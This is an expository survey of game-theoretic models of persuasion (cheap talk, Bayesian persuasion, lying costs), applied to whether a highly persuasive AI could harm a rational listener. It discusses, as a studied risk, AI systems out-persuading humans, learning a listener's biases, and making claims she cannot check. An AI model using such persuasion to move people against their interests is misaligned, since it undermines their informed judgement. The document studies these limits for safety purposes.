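# Game-theoretic models of communication with a sender who optimizes persuasion

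## The players, the rules and what a rational receiver is guaranteed

In game-theoretic models of persuasion, a sender communicates to influence a decision that a receiver makes. The sender knows something the receiver does not, or controls what she can learn, and its interests may differ from hers. Economists and political scientists have applied such models to advertising, lobbying, trials, financial disclosure and election campaigns. Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, identifies the field's central puzzle as why a receiver would pay attention to someone she knows is trying to change what she does.

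AI has made the puzzle more pressing. In four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*) found that AI systems shifted people's views on policy more than professional canvassers did, and more than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. A person who talks to such a system may still have some defence. The sender in the game-theoretic models picks the most persuasive strategy that the rules permit, so any limit on its power holds for every sender under those rules, however intelligent.

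### Terms

The state is a fact that the receiver does not know but that matters to her decision, such as whether a drug works or a borrower can repay. Her prior is the set of probabilities she gives to the possible states before she hears anything, and her posterior is the set she holds afterwards. What she can conclude from a message depends on how it was produced. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses "signal" in a technical sense, to mean a rule that fixes the probability of each message or test result in each state. A medical test has such a rule, and so does a salesman. If he praises every car, the probability of praise is 1 whether or not the car is sound.

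Write p(θ) for the prior probability of state θ, and π(m | θ) for the probability of message m in that state. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

Pr(θ | m) = π(m | θ) p(θ) / Σ π(m | θ′) p(θ′)

The sum runs over all states θ′. The numerator is the probability that θ is true and the message is m, and the denominator is the total probability of hearing m. In the salesman's case, π is the same in every state and cancels out, so the buyer's posterior equals her prior. She learns nothing from his praise, though she need not think he is wrong about any particular car.

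An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, together with beliefs, that neither party has a reason to abandon. Little uses the standard version for games of this kind. The sender's message must be its best choice in each state, given how the receiver will respond. The receiver's action must be her best choice given her beliefs. Her beliefs must follow from Bayes' rule, applied to the sender's actual strategy, except after messages the sender never sends, for which the rule gives no answer. The requirement on beliefs is demanding because the receiver, who does not know the state, must still know how the sender talks in each state and discount what she hears accordingly.

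### The approval example

One small example is enough to compare most of the models. A receiver must approve or reject a proposal, which is good with probability 0.3 and bad with probability 0.7. She gets a payoff of 1 for approving a good proposal or rejecting a bad one, and 0 otherwise. The sender gets 1 if she approves and 0 if she rejects, whether the proposal is good or bad. The numbers come from Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a prosecutor and a judge.

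Suppose the receiver believes the proposal is good with probability q. Her expected payoff is q if she approves and 1 − q if she rejects, so she approves when q is at least 1/2. At exactly 1/2 she is indifferent, and by convention she does what the sender prefers. Without a message, q is her prior of 0.3, so she rejects every proposal and is right 70 percent of the time. This gives her an expected payoff of 0.7, her prior-only payoff, which she can get by ignoring the sender. With perfect information she would get 1.

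Now add a test that passes 90 percent of good proposals and 20 percent of bad ones.

| Result | Share of all proposals | Her posterior that the proposal is good | Her best action | Correct decisions, as a share of all proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.41 | 0.66 | Approve | 0.27 |
| Fail | 0.59 | 0.05 | Reject | 0.56 |

She is now right 83 percent of the time. Hearing the message before acting raises her expected payoff by 0.13, a gain called the value of information.

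### Why no sender can raise her belief on average

The two posteriors in the table are far apart, but weighted by how often each result occurs they average 0.3, which is the prior. This holds for every signal. Multiply the probability of a message by the posterior after it, and the product is the probability that the message occurs and the proposal is good. Add these products over all messages:

Σ Pr(m) × Pr(good | m) = Σ Pr(good and m) = Pr(good)

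The messages cover every case in which the proposal is good, so the sum must equal the prior. As Little explains, if the receiver expected her belief to be higher, on average, after the conversation, she should raise it before the conversation starts. So if one message makes her more confident, some other message must make her less confident. If the sender is encouraging whatever the facts are, she learns that its encouragement carries no information.

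The result holds for an average computed with the receiver's own prior. A sender with a different prior can expect her belief to shift on average. Suppose the sender thinks that 60 percent of proposals are good and uses the test above. It then expects a pass 62 percent of the time, and expects her belief to rise from 0.3 to about 0.43 on average, while she expects no change on average. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives conditions under which a sender gains from persuasion for almost every pair of priors, even where it could gain nothing if both sides started with the same prior.

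The result also restricts only the receiver's beliefs, not her actions. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' rule requires only that the posteriors average to the prior, and that some signal can produce any distribution of posteriors that meets this condition. In the approval example, the receiver switches to approving when her belief reaches 1/2. The test leaves her average belief unchanged but raises her rate of approval from zero to 41 percent. So a sender that cannot raise her average belief may still change her average action, which is what the sender cares about.

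### Why listening cannot lower her expected payoff

The receiver has a simple protection: she can ignore the message. Suppose she decided in advance to reject whatever she heard. She would get 0.7, as before. A rational receiver instead picks the best action after each message, and after each message the best action is at least as good as rejecting. Her total therefore cannot fall below 0.7. In general form, with u(a, θ) for her payoff from action a in state θ and E for an expected value:

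Σ Pr(m) max E[u(a, θ) | m] ≥ max Σ Pr(m) E[u(a, θ) | m] = max E[u(a, θ)]

On the left she chooses an action after each message, while on the right she must choose one action for all messages. The two sides differ only in the order of summing and maximising, as Skyrms observes in *The Value of Knowledge*. The statistician I. J. Good published the argument in 1967, but Skyrms traces it back through Leonard Savage's 1954 work to two manuscript pages Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

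The gain is strictly positive only if some message would change her decision for the better. A laxer test that passes 90 percent of good proposals and 50 percent of bad ones gives her no gain. A pass raises her belief that a proposal is good to only 0.44, which is too low for her to accept it, so she rejects every proposal regardless of the result.

The proof doesn't depend on the sender's intelligence or motives, so the inequality holds even for a hostile sender of unlimited ability. But it guarantees the receiver only a minimum payoff, and a capable enough sender may leave her with no more than that. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) study an AI that sees a string of bits and a human who knows only the prior and tries to guess each bit correctly. The AI wants her to guess 1 as often as possible, and it openly commits to its signal. If the bits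 are independent, the AI's optimal signals change her guesses but leave her with exactly the payoff she would get from the prior alone.

Correlation between the bits can help her, because a message about one bit then carries information about others. But Yachbes and Tardos prove that the AI's optimal signals raise her payoff by at most half the difference between her prior-only payoff and perfect accuracy. Her payoff is thus at most 3/2 times what she would get alone. In a six-bit example, the ratio is 39/31, or about 1.26.

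### What the proof takes for granted

The receiver is guaranteed her floor of 70 percent accuracy only if she knows how messages are produced. Suppose she believes the sender is using the test that passes 20 percent of bad proposals, but the sender secretly passes everything. She then approves everything and is right only 30 percent of the time.

The receiver must also update correctly, and expect to. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who is sure that her captor will put a worm in her brain that makes her reason from the opposite of whatever an experiment reveals. She has no reason to welcome the experiment. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* shows that a receiver who merely gives some probability to updating badly can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant information, even if she would in fact have updated well. In Neth's example, a charming stranger at a racetrack offers an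 opinion on the horses. The listener could disregard it, but she may not trust herself to. This may be the most important condition when the sender is highly persuasive, because the receiver's ability to ignore the message depends on her as well as on the rules of the game.

The guarantee requires the receiver's preferences to stay fixed. If the conversation changes what she wants, there is no single standard for judging whether it left her better off. She must also lose nothing by listening, but in practice listening takes time. The median conversation in the first experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues lasted 14 minutes. Finally, the inquiry must not change the facts it investigates. Skyrms gives the example of a film in which Costello, whose job is to keep a match dry, uses it up by lighting it to check that it is dry.

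Lastly, the guarantee requires that no other player react to what the receiver knows. An insurer who sees that a customer has read the results of her genetic test may withdraw its offer, and she would then have been better off not reading them. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argues that such cases compare two different games, one in which the other players know she has information and one in which she has none. Within a single larger game, if only the receiver's information improves, she cannot be worse off in equilibrium. The condition applies to the sender too, because the proof holds the sender's signal fixed and compares listening with not listening. It does not show whether the sender would have offered the receiver something better if she had been harder to convince.

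### A shifted decision, an unlucky one and a bad policy

Discussions of persuasive AI often conflate three outcomes: a change in the receiver's actions, losses in particular cases, and a loss on average. In the approval example, the stricter test causes the first two but not the third. The receiver used to approve nothing and now approves 41 percent of proposals. These include the 14 percent of all proposals that are bad but pass the test, which she would have rejected without it, so about a third of her approvals are mistakes. Her average payoff still rises from 0.70 to 0.83. Neth likewise distinguishes being unlucky, which no theorem rules out, from being foreseeably worse off.

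Most measurements of persuasion concern the shift in what the receiver believes or does. Little defines a message as persuasive if it leads to an action that the sender likes better than what the receiver would have done without communication, regardless of whether the receiver gains or loses. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise measured how far people's agreement with a policy moved, compared with people who had chatted about something non-political. In the first two experiments, AI moved agreement by 13.9 points on a 100-point scale. This shift does not show that the AI harmed anyone's judgement. Nor does it contradict the average-posterior result, which averages over everything that might have been true. The ten policy positions were fixed, and the debaters had picked them because they expected to argue them well. If there are good arguments for those positions, rational listeners who had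 not heard the arguments should move towards the positions.

A story about a chatbot talking someone into a bad decision shows that one decision went badly, which also happens to careful receivers. To find a loss on average, a researcher has to compare many decisions with the truth and with what the same people would have decided alone. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) addresses this average loss when it likens superhuman persuasion to an intelligent adult convincing a child to act against the child's own interest. If the child fared that badly time after time, at least one condition of the proof would not hold.

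### What "superhumanly persuasive" could mean

In everyday speech, the phrase covers several abilities that enter the models in different places. One is knowing more facts. Hackenburg and colleagues found an advantage that at first looks like this one. Their AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims, and its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. A sender who knows more true facts does not threaten the minimum payoff that a rational receiver is guaranteed.

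It might also choose better signals, persuading more effectively with the same facts by deciding what to reveal and what to blur. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) places language models in Bayesian persuasion games and uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make them more persuasive. Each such game has a best signal, and a sender that has found it can't gain more by being cleverer. In the approval example, a student can work out the best signal by hand.

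A sender can also learn more about the receiver. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion* describes how AI has made it cheap to tailor a message to one person's personality and needs, which used to be slow and expensive. In *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026) model one thing a sender could learn, namely how strongly the receiver responds to evidence. Their receiver moves only a fraction α of the way from her prior to the correct posterior, and the sender does not know α. In the approval example, she approves only if the evidence would bring a fully rational person's belief to at least 0.3 + 0.2/α. This threshold is 0.7 when α is one half, and no evidence is enough when α is below about 0.29.

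The sender learns α by watching what the receiver does. It mostly errs toward signals that are stronger than necessary, because a signal slightly too strong loses little, whereas one slightly too weak loses the approval altogether. Pan and colleagues show that the sender's total shortfall relative to one that knew α from the start grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of rounds. A receiver who deals with the same system every day should therefore expect it to find her threshold quickly.

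The remaining possibility is that the sender offers interpretations the receiver cannot assess. It may add no data and only propose a way of reading what she already has, or it may make claims whose reliability she cannot judge. The proof fails in this case because she no longer knows how the messages relate to the state. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that listeners can be in this position. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up, and accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal amounts of persuasion. It is therefore doubtful that the AI's advantage came only from knowing more. Some of it may have come from making many claims whose accuracy people could not judge.

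### Three families of model

The main families of model differ in whether the receiver can check the sender's messages and whether the sender can commit, meaning bind itself to a signal before it knows the result. In cheap talk, neither is possible. Messages are costless and nonbinding, and in the approval example, where the sender wants approval in every state, they end up carrying no information. In verifiable disclosure, the sender still cannot commit, but the receiver can check its evidence, so the sender can withhold bad news but cannot forge good news. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender can commit. It chooses a signal openly and cannot hide or alter the result. Little calls the name "Bayesian persuasion" unfortunate because receivers in the other families also follow Bayes' rule. He also discusses models in which messages are costly or the sender cares about its reputation, which change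 what the sender wants to say as well as what it can say.

In equilibrium, the receiver in the approval example gets a payoff of at least 0.7 in all three families. How often she approves and how much her payoff exceeds 0.7 depend on the family.

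## Theory: when words cost nothing and cannot be checked

In cheap talk, the receiver cannot check the sender's messages, and the sender cannot commit in advance to a rule for choosing them. Examples include a salesman's praise for a product and much of what a chatbot tells its users.

### Why babbling is always possible

Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores the sender's messages and takes the action that is best under her prior (Wolitzky 2024, *Lecture 4*, notes for an MIT graduate course). The sender then gains nothing by choosing one message over another, so it may as well send the same one in every state. If it does, Bayes' rule leaves the receiver's belief at the prior, and she has no reason to stop ignoring the messages.

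The argument does not depend on what the sender wants, so even two parties with identical interests can end up babbling. A trustworthy sender differs from an untrustworthy one in that the game also has an equilibrium in which words carry information.

### A sender who always wants the same thing

Little proves that if the sender's payoff depends only on the receiver's action, and the sender always prefers a higher action, then no message in any equilibrium can move the receiver to a higher action than she would have taken without communication. If such a message existed, the sender would send it in every state. The receiver's belief after hearing it would then equal her prior, so she would have no reason to take the higher action.

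The sender in the approval example is of this kind. Let x be the highest probability of approval it can get from any message. The sender wants approval whether its proposal is good or bad, so it sends only messages that give it probability x. If x were above zero, then after each of these messages the receiver would have to believe that the proposal is good with probability at least 1/2. But her posteriors must average to her prior of 0.3, so x is zero and she approves no proposals.

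Eloquence does not affect this calculation. If a speech could win the receiver over, a sender with a bad proposal would give it too, so a receiver who knows this learns nothing from hearing it. A more intelligent sender can find better speeches, but it can find them for good and bad proposals alike, so the receiver still learns nothing from them.

Both sides would be better off if the sender could commit to reporting honestly. The sender would win approval 30 percent of the time instead of never, and the receiver would always be right instead of 70 percent of the time.

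Honest talk is possible if the sender cares enough about whether the receiver decides well. In Little's model, the sender's payoff puts weight w on getting a high action and weight 1 − w on the receiver's payoff. In the approval example, a sender with a bad proposal gets 1 − w if it tells the truth and the receiver rejects, and w if it lies and the receiver approves. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium when w is at most 1/2. Above 1/2, the sender prefers approval in both states, so the earlier proof applies and the receiver never approves. With only two actions, a small increase in w can take the receiver from complete information to none.

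### A sender who wants a little more than the truth warrants

With many possible actions, the change is more gradual. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender whose preferences differ from the receiver's by a limited amount. In the standard version of their model, the state θ is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The receiver picks a number a and loses (a − θ)², so her best choice is her expected value of θ. The sender loses (a − θ − b)², so it wants a to exceed θ by b, its bias. An example is a department that knows what a project will cost and wants a slightly larger budget.

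The sender would not report exact numbers honestly. If the receiver believed each number, the sender would add b to it, and if she subtracted b from each report, the sender would add 2b.

But the receiver can still believe vague reports. If two messages would lead her to choose different actions, the sender prefers the action closer to θ + b, so it induces the lower action in all states below some boundary and the higher one in all states above it. Every equilibrium therefore divides the range of states into intervals, and the sender reveals only which interval contains θ. The receiver then chooses the midpoint of that interval.

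Call the boundaries θ₀ = 0, θ₁, θ₂ and so on up to 1. At a boundary θₙ the sender must be indifferent between the midpoints on either side, so θₙ + b lies exactly halfway between them:

θₙ + b − (θₙ₋₁ + θₙ)/2 = (θₙ + θₙ₊₁)/2 − θₙ − b

Rearranging gives

θₙ₊₁ − θₙ = (θₙ − θₙ₋₁) + 4b

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest has length L, then N intervals have a total length of NL + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since L must be positive, N intervals fit only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. The largest possible number, in the form that Kartik (2003), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, gives it, is the smallest integer at or above

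−1/2 + (1/2)√(1 + 2/b)

Two intervals require 4b to be less than 1. Once b reaches 1/4, only babbling is left.

When b = 0.1, the formula gives 1.79, so at most two intervals fit. Their lengths add up to 1 and differ by 0.4, so they are 0.3 and 0.7, and the receiver chooses 0.15 after the lower message and 0.65 after the higher one. A sender at the boundary of 0.3 would like her to choose 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both 0.15 and 0.65. The receiver's mean squared error is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. Under babbling she always chooses 0.5, and the error is 1/12, or about 0.083.

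| Bias b | Largest number of intervals | Lengths | Receiver's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | from 0.02 to 0.26 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.33, 0.53 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 0.083 |

Statements against the sender's interest are more precise. At b = 0.1, a report of "low" narrows the state to a range of width 0.3, while "high" leaves a range of width 0.7. The receiver's average action is 0.5 with or without the conversation, so the sender does not push it upwards overall.

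Wolitzky shows that the sender's expected loss equals the receiver's mean squared error plus b². At b = 0.1, the sender's expected loss is 0.041 with two intervals and 0.093 with babbling, so both sides prefer the more informative equilibrium. The loss would fall to 0.01 if the receiver could trust the sender to report exactly, but the sender cannot achieve this because it would exaggerate once the receiver trusted it.

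The sender's difficulty is that it can exaggerate slightly. Wolitzky considers a case where the state can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, so the smallest possible lie is 1/4. A sender with a bias of 1/8 or less has no reason to lie, because even the smallest lie would move the receiver's action at least as far above the sender's ideal as the truth leaves it below. At a bias of 3/16, a sender in state 0 would rather claim 1/4, so full honesty is no longer an equilibrium.

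### Several actions or issues

A sender whose motives are known to everyone and do not depend on the state can still say something believable, but it needs more than one thing to talk about. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) shows that such a sender can credibly compare things even when it cannot credibly praise any of them.

Their example is a seller with two products and a buyer who will buy at most one. Each product's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and so is the value of keeping her money. The seller wants a sale but does not care which product she buys. If it says nothing, she expects each product to be worth 1/2 and buys with probability 1/2. If it tells her which one is better, she expects that one to be worth 2/3 and buys with probability 2/3. Either recommendation is equally good for the seller, so it has no reason to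 lie. The buyer's expected payoff also rises, from 0.625 to about 0.72.

The same idea changes the outcome of the approval example. Suppose the sender brings two proposals, each good with probability 0.3 independently of the other. The receiver earns 1 for each correct decision, and the sender earns 1 for each approval. The sender names the better proposal, or picks one at random if they are equally good. The named proposal is good unless both are bad, so it is good with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, just enough for the receiver to approve it. The other is good with probability 0.09, so she rejects it. The sender gets exactly one approval whichever proposal it names, so she can believe it. Half of all proposals now win approval, compared with none before, but her share of correct decisions rises only from 70 to 71 percent. Knowing the sender's motives still protects her from a loss on average,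 but it doesn't prevent a large change in her decisions.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh's general result covers a receiver who estimates two or more quantities and acts on her estimates. Wolitzky's version of the proof is geometric. With two quantities, each state is a point on a plane, and the sender says on which side of a line through some point in the middle the state lies. One of the two answers may be better for the sender. Rotating the line by half a turn swaps the two sides, which reverses the sign of the first answer's advantage over the second, so the advantage must be zero at some angle along the way. At that angle the sender is indifferent between the two answers and has no reason to lie.

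The sender gains from informative talk if its preferences are quasiconvex, meaning that it never prefers an average of two actions to the better of the two. With the opposite preferences, informative talk leaves it worse off than babbling. Wolitzky doubts that informative equilibria are reasonable in that case, since the sender could do better by keeping quiet.

A harder case is a sender with a favourite among the options. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, describe a think tank advising a lawmaker on two reforms. One reform is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker passes a reform only if she is at least 75 percent sure it is the good one. The think tank gets a payoff of 2 if she passes the second reform, 1 if she passes the first and 0 if she keeps the status quo. Without advice she keeps the status quo.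 If she trusted its advice completely, the think tank would always recommend the second reform, so she would have no reason to trust it.

The think tank can solve the problem by making its favourite message less convincing. It recommends the second reform whenever that reform is good, and also one time in three when it is bad. When it recommends the second reform, the lawmaker is exactly 75 percent sure that the reform is good, and she passes it half the time. When it recommends the first, she is completely convinced. Each message is now worth 1 to the think tank, so it has no reason to deviate. Lipnowski and Ravid call this degrading self-serving information. The think tank gets 1 instead of 0, and the lawmaker passes some reform two times in three.

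They prove that the method is general. Suppose the sender could use any signal it liked, and chose one whose worst message still gave it a payoff of at least s. If s is also no lower than its payoff from saying nothing, then some cheap-talk equilibrium gives it exactly s. The sender can always weaken messages that are too favourable but cannot strengthen the unfavourable ones, so the worst message limits its payoff.

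A graph of the think tank's best payoff against the lawmaker's probability that the second reform is good shows the limit. The payoff is 1 up to a probability of 1/4, 0 between 1/4 and 3/4, and 2 from 3/4 upwards. Cheap talk lets the think tank fill the dip up to the height of its lower side. The resulting curve, called the quasiconcave envelope, is the lowest curve without dips that lies on or above the original, and it gives the think tank 1 at the prior of 1/2. In the approval example, the sender's payoff is 0 for beliefs below 1/2 and 1 from there on. That graph has no dip to fill, so the sender gets 0 at a prior of 0.3. Lipnowski and Ravid reach the same conclusion for a think tank with a single reform to promote.

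In another of their examples, a broker earns a fee on every trade, whether the client buys or sells. If the client's current holdings are right on average, the broker can credibly say whether the client's ideal holding is above or below the median, since either message leads to trade. The broker reveals the same information whatever the fee, so the client does better with a broker who charges a lower fee.

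### How fragile such equilibria are

In all these examples the sender is exactly indifferent between its messages and chooses the informative one without any reason to. Suppose that, in the two-proposal version of the approval example, the sender slightly prefers that one of the proposals be approved, and the receiver doesn't know which. The sender then always recommends its favourite, so its recommendation gives no information about quality. The receiver's belief stays at 0.3, and she rejects both proposals.

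Diehl and Kuzmics proved in 2021 that only the trivial equilibria in Chakraborty and Harbaugh's setting survive slight uncertainty about the sender's preferences, as *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) reports. Barton (2022), in *Robust Communication*, extends the result to games with a finite number of actions. A sender with even a small private taste is almost never exactly indifferent between messages, so it follows its taste, and its message reveals that taste instead of the state. Barton concludes that the equilibria with fully known motives do not describe realistic communication between parties whose preferences are independent.

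Sympathy for the receiver can restore communication, even if it is tiny compared with the sender's wish for approval. If the sender of the two proposals cares more about her being right than about its private favourite, it will name the good proposal whenever exactly one is good. It follows its own taste only when both are good or neither is. If that taste is equally likely to favour either proposal, the named one is again good with probability 0.51, and she approves it.

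Sympathy does not preserve every equilibrium, however. In *Robust equilibria in binary cheap-talk games*, Steg, Garashli and colleagues (2023) return to the think tank, which can get any payoff between 0 and 1 in some equilibrium. They let its preferences depend slightly on which reform is good. Only the equilibria with payoffs of 0 and 1 survive for a whole range of such changes. For a payoff in between, the think tank would have to be indifferent between its messages in both states, and the lawmaker has too few actions to make it so. For a payoff of 1, it has to be indifferent only when the first reform is good. Steg and colleagues prove that in games with two states, the sender's highest equilibrium payoff always survives for a range of changes, but only babbling survives every small change.

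Barton also finds that the effect of sympathy depends on the kind of decision. Sympathy helps communication when a broker wants large trades in either direction, but it can hinder communication when an insurance broker offers policies with increasing levels of cover and earns more on the more expensive ones.

*Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) finds that some cheap-talk equilibria are also very vulnerable when the receiver has even a tiny amount of private information about the state. The sender's best equilibrium under commitment is not similarly vulnerable to this information.

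These results make it hard to predict how much a sender with several options can influence a receiver, because the answer can depend on preferences too slight for the receiver or an outside analyst to measure. The result for a single proposal is much more robust, because a sender that strongly wants approval in both states still wants it after a small change in its preferences.

### Which equilibrium to expect

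The Crawford–Sobel model with b = 0.1 has two equilibria, including babbling, which is always an equilibrium, and the theory so far does not determine which one will occur. Crawford and Sobel show that, under further assumptions, both sides expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most intervals, but this doesn't explain how they would reach it.

Wolitzky describes a test that Chen, Kartik and Sobel proposed. An equilibrium passes if a sender in the lowest state does not wish it could prove its state, because a confession against its own interest ought to be believable. With b = 0.1, a sender in state 0 wants the receiver to choose 0.1. Under babbling she chooses 0.5, which misses by 0.4. If she knew the state, she would choose 0, which misses by only 0.1. The sender would therefore want to confess, and babbling fails the test. With two intervals she chooses 0.15, which the sender prefers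 to the result of confessing. In the uniform example, only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes.

*Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) gets the same answer from the fact that words already have an order. The paper assumes that the sender never uses a lower message in a higher state, and that the receiver never responds to a higher message with a lower action. It then repeatedly discards any strategy for which some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. Under a condition that the uniform example meets, only the most informative outcome is left. Players who keep adjusting to each other's last strategy also reach this outcome. In that equilibrium the sender uses only the highest messages available, and so exaggerates whatever the state, and the receiver allows for it.

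These arguments favour informative talk when the two sides' interests are close enough to permit it. They don't help the sender in the approval example, because every equilibrium there has the same outcome.

### When lying has a price

Lying usually has some cost. A company that inflates its earnings has to falsify accounts and risks a penalty, and many people dislike lying even when no one can catch them. Kartik adds such a cost to the Crawford–Sobel model. A sender in state θ who claims to be in state r bears a cost of k(r − θ)², where k sets its scale.

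In the equilibria he studies, the sender almost always claims a higher state than the true one, and the receiver discounts the claim correctly. Telling the truth would not help the sender, because the receiver would discount that too. In low states, each state leads to a different claim, so the receiver can work out the state exactly. In all states above some cutoff, the sender claims the maximum because it has run out of larger claims to make.

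Suppose b = 0.3 and k = 0.3. Without a lying cost, a bias this large would permit only babbling. With it, the cutoff is about 0.24 by Kartik's equations. A sender in state 0.2 claims the state is about 0.71, and the receiver correctly concludes that it is 0.2. In every state above the cutoff, the sender claims the state is 1. The receiver's mean squared error falls from 0.083 under babbling to about 0.036. In general, talk is uninformative only if b is at least k + 1/4, and the sender's reports approach the truth as k grows. Kartik suggests that lying costs fit the experiments in which people reveal more than cheap-talk theory predicts.

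A cost of lying may also increase the sender's influence without helping the receiver. Suppose the sender in the approval example loses 0.5 whenever it calls a bad proposal good. In one equilibrium, it calls every good proposal good and lies about three in seven bad ones. A proposal it calls good is then good with probability exactly 1/2, and the receiver approves half of these proposals. A lie wins approval with probability 0.5 and costs 0.5, so a sender with a bad proposal is indifferent between lying and telling the truth. The receiver now approves 30 percent of all proposals, but half of those she approves are bad, and her payoff is still 0.7. She can rely on the sender to be honest only if a lie costs at least as much as an approval is worth.

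Gullible receivers can limit exaggeration much as a penalty for lying does. If the receiver might take a claim literally, a sender with a small bias does not want to exaggerate too much, because the receiver might then take a more extreme action than the sender wants. This does not restrain a sender that always prefers a higher action, so it will make the largest claim it can.

### What the receiver has to know

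In the approval example, the receiver cannot be talked into anything if she knows that the sender wants approval whether or not the proposal is good, and that it could say the same things in either case. This holds even if she cannot follow the argument. Being excellent at judging arguments does not protect her if she mistakes the sender for an ally.

The size of the mistake matters. Suppose the receiver thinks that the sender is an honest adviser with probability h, and otherwise a promoter who calls every proposal good. When she hears "good", her belief that the proposal really is good becomes

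0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7(1 − h))

This reaches 1/2 when h is 4/7, or about 57 percent. She rejects everything when h is below that level and approves whatever the sender calls good when h is above it. If h is 0.6 and she is right about it, she approves 58 percent of proposals and makes the correct decision 72 percent of the time. If she believes that h is 0.6 but every sender she meets is a promoter, she approves everything and is right only 30 percent of the time. A promoter facing such a receiver gains far more by raising her estimate of h from 50 to 60 percent than by making better arguments about the proposal.

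Skill in judging arguments can help the receiver if strong arguments are harder to find for bad proposals than for good ones, because the sender's messages then carry some evidence and are no longer pure cheap talk. This advantage shrinks as the sender gets better at arguing. If the sender can make an equally convincing case for either side, its arguments are cheap talk, and the receiver is safe only if she realises this and stops treating a convincing case as a sign of a good proposal.

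Distrust also makes her miss good proposals that honest advisers recommend. Even if she knows that half of all senders are honest, she still rejects every proposal and stays at 70 percent. She cannot find out which kind of sender she is facing by asking, because a sender's assurance that it has her interests at heart is also cheap talk, and a promoter will give it as readily as an honest adviser.

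## Theory: when the sender can fix in advance how evidence is produced

A promoter's assurances are worthless because it chooses them after seeing the proposal. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender instead commits to a signal before it knows the state. Few AI systems are in this position. As *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) points out, a language model usually gives advice after seeing the relevant facts and cannot bind itself to a signal that outsiders can verify. Bayesian persuasion still matters for such systems because, as Kamenica and Gentzkow prove, it sets an upper limit on what a sender can gain from persuading a rational receiver in any communication game.

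### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow set the approval example in court. The receiver is a judge, approval is a conviction, and 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The sender is a prosecutor, who decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses. The law requires him to report everything he finds.

If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everyone. If he always finds out the truth, she convicts 30 percent of defendants. His best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant. It incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7 and otherwise clears him. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is then guilty with probability exactly 1/2, which is just enough for the judge to convict.

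| Investigation | Convictions | Innocent share of those convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 70% |
| Incriminates 90% of the guilty and 20% of the innocent | 41% | 34% | 83% |
| Perfect | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| The prosecutor's best | 60% | 50% | 70% |

No investigation can produce more convictions, because the judge convicts a group of defendants only if at least half of them are guilty. With 30 guilty people in every 100, she can convict at most 60. The prosecutor would lose every conviction if his investigation incriminated any more innocent defendants. For example, if it incriminated half of them along with all the guilty, an incriminated defendant would be guilty with probability 0.46, and the judge would acquit everyone.

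The judge knows that 70 percent of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, yet she still convicts 60 percent of defendants. She is right 70 percent of the time, just as she would be if she ignored him and acquitted everyone. Out of every 100 defendants, she wrongly convicts 30 instead of wrongly acquitting 30. Her payoff counts the two kinds of mistake equally, so on average she neither gains nor loses. If she thought a wrongful conviction worse than a wrongful acquittal, she would require a higher probability of guilt, and the prosecutor would design his investigation to reach that probability instead.

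### Reading the sender's best payoff off a graph

The same method solves much more general problems. Any set of posteriors that averages to the prior is available to the sender, and Bayes' rule, read backwards, gives the signal that produces it:

π(m | θ) = Pr(m) × Pr(θ | m) / p(θ)

The prosecutor wants a posterior of 0.5 with probability 0.6 and a posterior of 0 with probability 0.4. These average to the prior of 0.3, as they must. The evidence must therefore incriminate a guilty defendant with probability 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 1 and an innocent one with probability 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.7 = 3/7.

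The sender can therefore choose posteriors directly instead of choosing tests and witnesses. This choice can be shown on a graph with the receiver's belief on the horizontal axis and, on the vertical axis, the sender's payoff from the action the receiver takes at that belief. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 for beliefs below 1/2 and 1 for beliefs of 1/2 or more. If a signal leads to one of two beliefs, the sender's average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the two corresponding points on the graph. The prosecutor's best line runs from (0, 0) to (1/2, 1), and its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6.

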